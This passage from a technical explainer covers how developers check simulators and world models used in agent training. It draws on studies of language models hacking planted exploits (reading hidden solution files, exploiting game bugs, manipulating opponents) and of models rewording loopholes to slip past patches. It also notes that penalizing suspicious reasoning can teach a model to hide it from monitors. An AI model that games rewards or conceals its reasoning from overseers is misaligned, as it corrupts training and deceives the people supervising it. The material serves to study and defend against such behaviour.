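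Real episodes are usually the expensive part. If a policy's true success rate is p, the standard error of its measured rate over n episodes is √(p(1 − p)/n). Suppose the simulated rate is 80% and the real rate is 70%, and simulated episodes are so cheap that the first figure is practically exact. The ten-point gap equals two standard errors when

2 × √(0.7 × 0.3/n) = 0.10, so n = 84.

| Simulated success | Real success | Real episodes needed |
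|---|---|---|
| 80% | 70% | 84 |
| 80% | 75% | 300 |
| 80% | 79% | about 6,600 |

Even these numbers are optimistic. With 84 episodes, the measured gap would fall below two standard errors by chance about half the time. Developers need about 170 episodes for an 80% chance of exceeding that threshold. Frequent testing also causes false alarms. If developers test after each of 20 updates and raise an alarm whenever the real rate falls two standard errors short, about 37% of training runs will have at least one false alarm, even with a perfectly faithful simulator.

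A small gap can also hide large errors, because a simulator that wrongly accepts some bookings and wrongly rejects as many others still has the right success rate. Replaying the same actions in both environments and comparing the results of each attempt would expose these errors. Neither test covers situations the policy avoids, such as the short strides the walking robot never tries.

### Disagreement between models

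Developers can look for unreliable predictions without collecting new real episodes by training several world models on the same recordings, each from a different random start. The models tend to agree where the recordings contain plenty of examples, but their predictions differ where examples are few. If three models predict a 90%, 50% and 10% chance that a gripper picks up a cup, none of those predictions is a good basis for training.

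Two methods from 2020, MOPO and MOReL, built this idea into training for agents that learn entirely from fixed recordings. MOPO replaces each predicted reward r with

r − λu,

where u is the largest uncertainty that any of the models reports about its own prediction and λ sets the size of the penalty. MOReL ends the imagined attempt with a large negative reward once the models' predictions differ by more than a threshold. Both keep the policy close to situations that the recordings cover. They relied on networks small enough to train several at a time, which is much harder to afford with a video generator of five billion parameters.

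Agreement between models is weak evidence that their predictions are correct when the models share training data. If nobody recorded the delivery robot near a high kerb, five models will all predict flat pavement there, and their disagreement will be close to zero. Changing the random start does not fix this. Training each model on different recordings helps if at least some of them include the kerb.

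A single model can also give a failure such a low probability that it never appears in a handful of imagined attempts. *STRESSDREAM* (Seo, Veer and colleagues, 2026) searches for such failures. Its video generators start from random noise, which determines the footage once the starting images and the robot's actions are fixed. The method adjusts this noise until a vision-language model detects a described event in the footage, such as coffee beans spilling. It also keeps the noise statistically similar to ordinary random noise, because the footage otherwise becomes implausible.

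Searching the model for failures raised the share that the evaluation caught from 54% to 94%. Choosing actions that avoided these failures raised a robot policy's success rate from 39% to 71%. But the search can only find failures that are possible under the model. If the model has learned that a certain grasp always works, the search won't find cases where that grasp fails.

### Scoring hallucinated footage

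*HaWMPO* trains a separate detector to flag unreliable footage generated by a robot's world model. The detector receives eight generated frames, the actions that led to them, the current image and the first image of the attempt. To train it, *HaWMPO* has the world model generate footage for recorded actions and compares it with the real camera footage for similarity in appearance, depth and motion. It combines these three measures with a rating of image quality into a hallucination score H between 0 and 1. Once trained, the detector no longer needs real footage.

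The developers tested the detector on 50 clips, 18 of which people had judged to be hallucinated. When a hallucinated clip was compared with one of the others, the detector gave the hallucinated clip the higher score 94% of the time. Choosing the clip with poorer image quality identified the hallucinated one only 31% of the time, which is worse than guessing, so sharp footage is not a sign of accuracy.

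During training, the reward R becomes

(1 − αH) × R.

With α = 0.3, a success in footage with H = 0.8 gets a reward of 0.76, and one with H = 0.1 gets 0.97. The policy therefore learns more from successes that look reliable, but only when a group contains several successes. If only one attempt in a group of eight succeeds and the others get zero, its advantage is about +2.47 whether its reward is 0.76 or 1, because GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the rewards, which shrinks in proportion to the penalized reward. The penalty therefore has no effect on a lone false success, which is the kind that distorts training the most.

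The results after 200 training steps on three groups of LIBERO tasks are mixed.

| Task group | Without the detector | With the detector, α = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| Spatial | 69.2% | 77.2% |
| Object | 49.6% | 52.2% |
| Goal | 64.0% | 61.6% |

At α = 1, success on the Goal tasks reached 66.2%. The right strength therefore depends on the tasks, and finding it requires testing in the target environment. On a physical robot, the trained policy succeeded in 32 of 40 attempts, compared with 29 for WoVR's method without its refit and 27 for the initial policy. Both differences are smaller than two standard errors.

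The world model stayed frozen. In a loop that refits it, each new version would make different errors, and a detector trained on earlier errors could miss them.

### Checks from outside the loop

When the simulator or a judge decides what counts as success, developers can compare the reward with a correctness check that training does not affect, such as running code or reading a database. In the leak experiment with coding tasks, the difference between reward and true accuracy grew well before accuracy on held-out tasks fell. Developers can track this difference by checking only a random sample of attempts. However, the check will contain any mistakes made by the person who wrote it.

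Testing the policy in a different simulator can reveal skills that depend on the quirks of the training simulator, as it did for the LOGIGEN agent that trained with a predictable simulated customer. But a steady score across simulators is only weak evidence that the skills are general if both simulators are language models trained as obliging assistants, because they may share the same quirks.

Two agents trained in different environments can be compared only on a common test. A frozen set of reference tasks that never enters training gives every version of the agent the same test. Zong and colleagues' pooled results on co-evolution include only studies that tested a static and an evolving version under the same conditions.

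*Environment Evolution for Terminal Agents* (2026) compares ways of generating practice environments for agents that work through a computer's command line. In the co-evolving version, after every 50 training steps, a language model analyses the agent's failed attempts and writes harder environments aimed at the agent's weaknesses. Another version makes each starting environment harder over 15 generations without running the agent. Both versions use the same number of environments, written by the same model.

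On Terminal-Bench 2.1, a fixed outside benchmark, the agent trained with the version that did not respond to it peaked at 71.5%, compared with 62.9% for co-evolution. With a second model, the peaks were 64.9% and 55.1%. This is evidence that an environment can be useful without responding to its agent. However, the two methods also differ in how they make environments harder, so responsiveness to the agent may not explain the gap.

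Reference tasks cover only what their authors thought to include. They also lose value once an agent solves nearly all of them.

### Planting exploits on purpose

Roth, Samanta and colleagues (2026), in *Hack-Verifiable Environments*, place known exploits in an environment, so that a program can record with certainty when an agent uses one. They took TextArena, a collection of text games, and gave the agent a small simulated file system next to each game. It contains one or more of four temptations:

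- A hidden file holds the solution, such as the secret word in Wordle. Opening it counts as a hack.
- The game's source code, which the agent can read, contains a bug. In Tower of Hanoi, for example, the game accepts a large disk on top of a smaller one.
- In two-player games, a file contains the opponent's instructions.
- Another file feeds text into what the opponent reads at every turn, so the agent can try to manipulate its moves.

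Roth and colleagues tested 12 language models on 21 games, with five runs of three consecutive games for each. The models hacked in an average of 17.2% of runs across the four kinds of exploit, ranging from 8.5% for GPT-5.4 to 28.5% for Grok 4.1 Fast. GPT-5.4 never opened a solution file but exploited the bugs in 28% of runs, so a model's clean record on one kind of exploit is weak evidence that it will avoid another. The figures for bugs are rough because they come from only about 25 runs per model.

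Most models hacked more as the games got harder, so a curriculum that raises the difficulty could increase hacking without becoming less faithful. Telling the models not to hack reduced hacking but did not eliminate it. In longer runs of ten Wordle games, after a model first opened the solution file, it almost always opened it again.

A flag does not establish intent, since an agent may open a file while exploring, and a weak player may trigger a bug by accident. Roth and colleagues tested finished models and leave the use of such environments in training to future work. Developers who want to monitor a training run could test the agent in these environments between updates, with learning switched off. If learning stayed on, the agent would still earn the ordinary reward for winning by a hack, so training would teach it the exploits. The test measures how readily an agent uses an exploit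 it finds, but it does not count the exploits that nobody planted.

The table collects the signals.

| Signal | What it can reveal | Main cost | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old and new policies in old and new environments | Whether the agent improved or the environment got easier | Saved versions and more simulated episodes | Faults that both versions share |
| Simulated against real results | Leniency towards the current policy, and exploitation by it | Real episodes | Situations the policy avoids |
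| Disagreement between models | Predictions with little data behind them | Training several models | Errors the models share |
| Reward against an outside check | False successes | A reliable check for a sample of attempts | Mistakes in the check itself |
| A different simulator | Skills that depend on one simulator's quirks | Building a second simulator | Leniency common to both |
| Frozen reference tasks | Progress and forgetting, on a constant scale | Keeping good tasks out of training | Anything the tasks do not cover |
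| Planted exploits | Readiness to use an exploit | Building the exploits and hiding them | Exploits nobody planted |

### After an alarm

The easiest response is to reject the latest update and keep using the previous environment. This makes sense when comparing the old and new versions suggests that the update caused the problem. Work on the ten-hero game used a similar rule for policies, accepting a new anchor only after a test in real games. A developer who rejects updates too readily ends up with a simulator that stops changing and keeps all the errors those updates would have fixed.

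If the fault is older, developers have to restore an earlier environment and usually an earlier policy too, because the current policy has already learned from the fault. The training data matters just as much, because false successes left in the recordings or faulty tasks left in the generator's store may bring the fault back at the next update. Developers therefore need to save the environment, the policy and the data together.

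Learning what the target environment does requires new real data, which neither response provides. This data is most useful where simulated and real attempts diverge. Developers can refit a world model again with those recordings. If the environment is written as code, they need to find the missing rule and add it.

Developers can also limit how far each update may move the simulator. By the simulation lemma, if an update changes at most 1% of the probability of the next state in any situation, no policy's return can change by more than 0.83 out of a maximum of 10 at γ = 0.9. A more practical rule is to rerun a fixed group of saved policies after each update and reject the update if any of their scores moves by more than, say, three points. Small changes can still add up. Ten updates could each make the environment three points easier and pass every test, so developers also need to compare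 each version with a fixed early one. These limits delay good repairs as much as bad changes, and they can conflict with a curriculum, which is supposed to move away from its starting point.

### When closing one loophole opens the search for another

When a repair removes one way of earning reward, training keeps searching among the others. In 2019, Bowen Baker and colleagues at OpenAI trained simulated teams to play hide-and-seek among movable boxes and ramps. The hiders learned to barricade themselves with boxes. The seekers then learned to use ramps to climb over the barricades, and the hiders responded by locking the ramps in place before the search began.

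The seekers next learned to exploit a flaw in the simulated physics. A seeker standing on a box could still grip it and move, taking the box along, so it could ride the box to the shelter and get over the wall. The hiders then learned to lock the boxes too. Each side had to adapt because its opponents were learning, while the physics stayed the same. The researchers also changed the environment in response to the agents. In some runs, hiders ran off with a box indefinitely, until the researchers added a penalty for leaving the play area.

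In *Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society*, Liu, Mou and colleagues (2026) made patching loopholes part of the training loop. Their test bed, SocioHack, consists of 72 simulated systems of rules, including 32 based on real regulations from which the researchers removed later amendments. A language model reads the rules and the scoring, then writes a plan. A second, frozen language model identifies the plan's actions, their consequences and the points they earn. Whenever a plan exploits a loophole, the system writes a patch that forbids it, adds the patch to the rules for the next round, and gives no points to plans that violate a patch.

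In one environment, a traveller scores points for saving money on flights. In a plan that emerged from training, the traveller buys tickets to a more distant city but gets off at the stopover, takes only hand luggage so that no bag travels on, and keeps the frequent-flyer account off the booking. The plan matched nine of the ten real amendments that the researchers had removed.

Across the 32 real regulations, a model trained with reinforcement learning rediscovered 61% of the loopholes that the amendments had closed. The same model found 43% when its parameters stayed fixed but it saw its own growing list of patches. Learning from the reward therefore added to what the model could find from the list of patches alone.

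Liu and colleagues extended training from 10 to 100 rounds in five environments. The best scores mostly came early, but new loopholes kept appearing until the end. Later plans often scored lower and used the same trick, reworded to comply with the patches. The model could reuse a trick because many patches banned only its visible form and left its mechanism intact. Making penalties up to 20 times as large delayed the first loophole but hardly changed how many the model eventually found.

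Some of this redirection follows from the design, since a patched plan earns zero and only unpatched ones can earn anything. A language model also matched plans to amendments, though it agreed with human judgments on 93 of 100 pairs. The claim that loopholes became subtler rests on a close reading of a few environments. Still, the long runs give developers reason to doubt a patch that only stops an alert. For the travel agent, forbidding the phrase "approval is not needed" would leave the exploit in place, but making the booking system look up the approval would remove it.

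### When the monitor becomes a target

A monitoring signal is most trustworthy when training doesn't depend on it. *HaWMPO* includes its hallucination score in the reward, so training favours accurate footage and any footage the detector wrongly rates as accurate. Developers could train a second detector on different clips, keep it out of the reward, and check whether the two detectors' scores diverge. Monitors that read a language model's written reasoning carry the same risk, because penalizing suspicious reasoning can teach the model to leave it out of what it writes. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) describes the company's layered system for monitoring its models and discusses how to monitor agents without giving them an incentive to hide what they do.

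Using a signal to choose between saved policies also makes it less reliable, even if no reward includes it. Suppose 20 policies all have a real success rate of 70%, and developers test each in 84 real episodes and keep the best. The standard error is five points, and the highest of 20 such results is on average about nine points too high, so the chosen policy appears to succeed about 79% of the time. If its success rate in simulation is 80%, the test shows a gap of about one point between simulation and reality, when the gap it was meant to detect is ten points.

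Evaluating the chosen policy on fresh episodes corrects this. *EvoPolicyGym* (2026), a benchmark in which language-model agents repeatedly rewrite a policy's code, keeps feedback, selection and final scoring separate. Agents see feedback only from training tasks, and the benchmark uses hidden validation tasks to select a version and a different hidden set to score it.

Repairs can also leave a monitor with nothing it can detect. Suppose a simulator has 100 exploitable faults and a monitor detects 90 of them. Once developers repair those 90, the alarms stop, but training can still reinforce exploits of the other ten. To find those, developers need a signal they did not use to choose the repairs, such as a new batch of real episodes.
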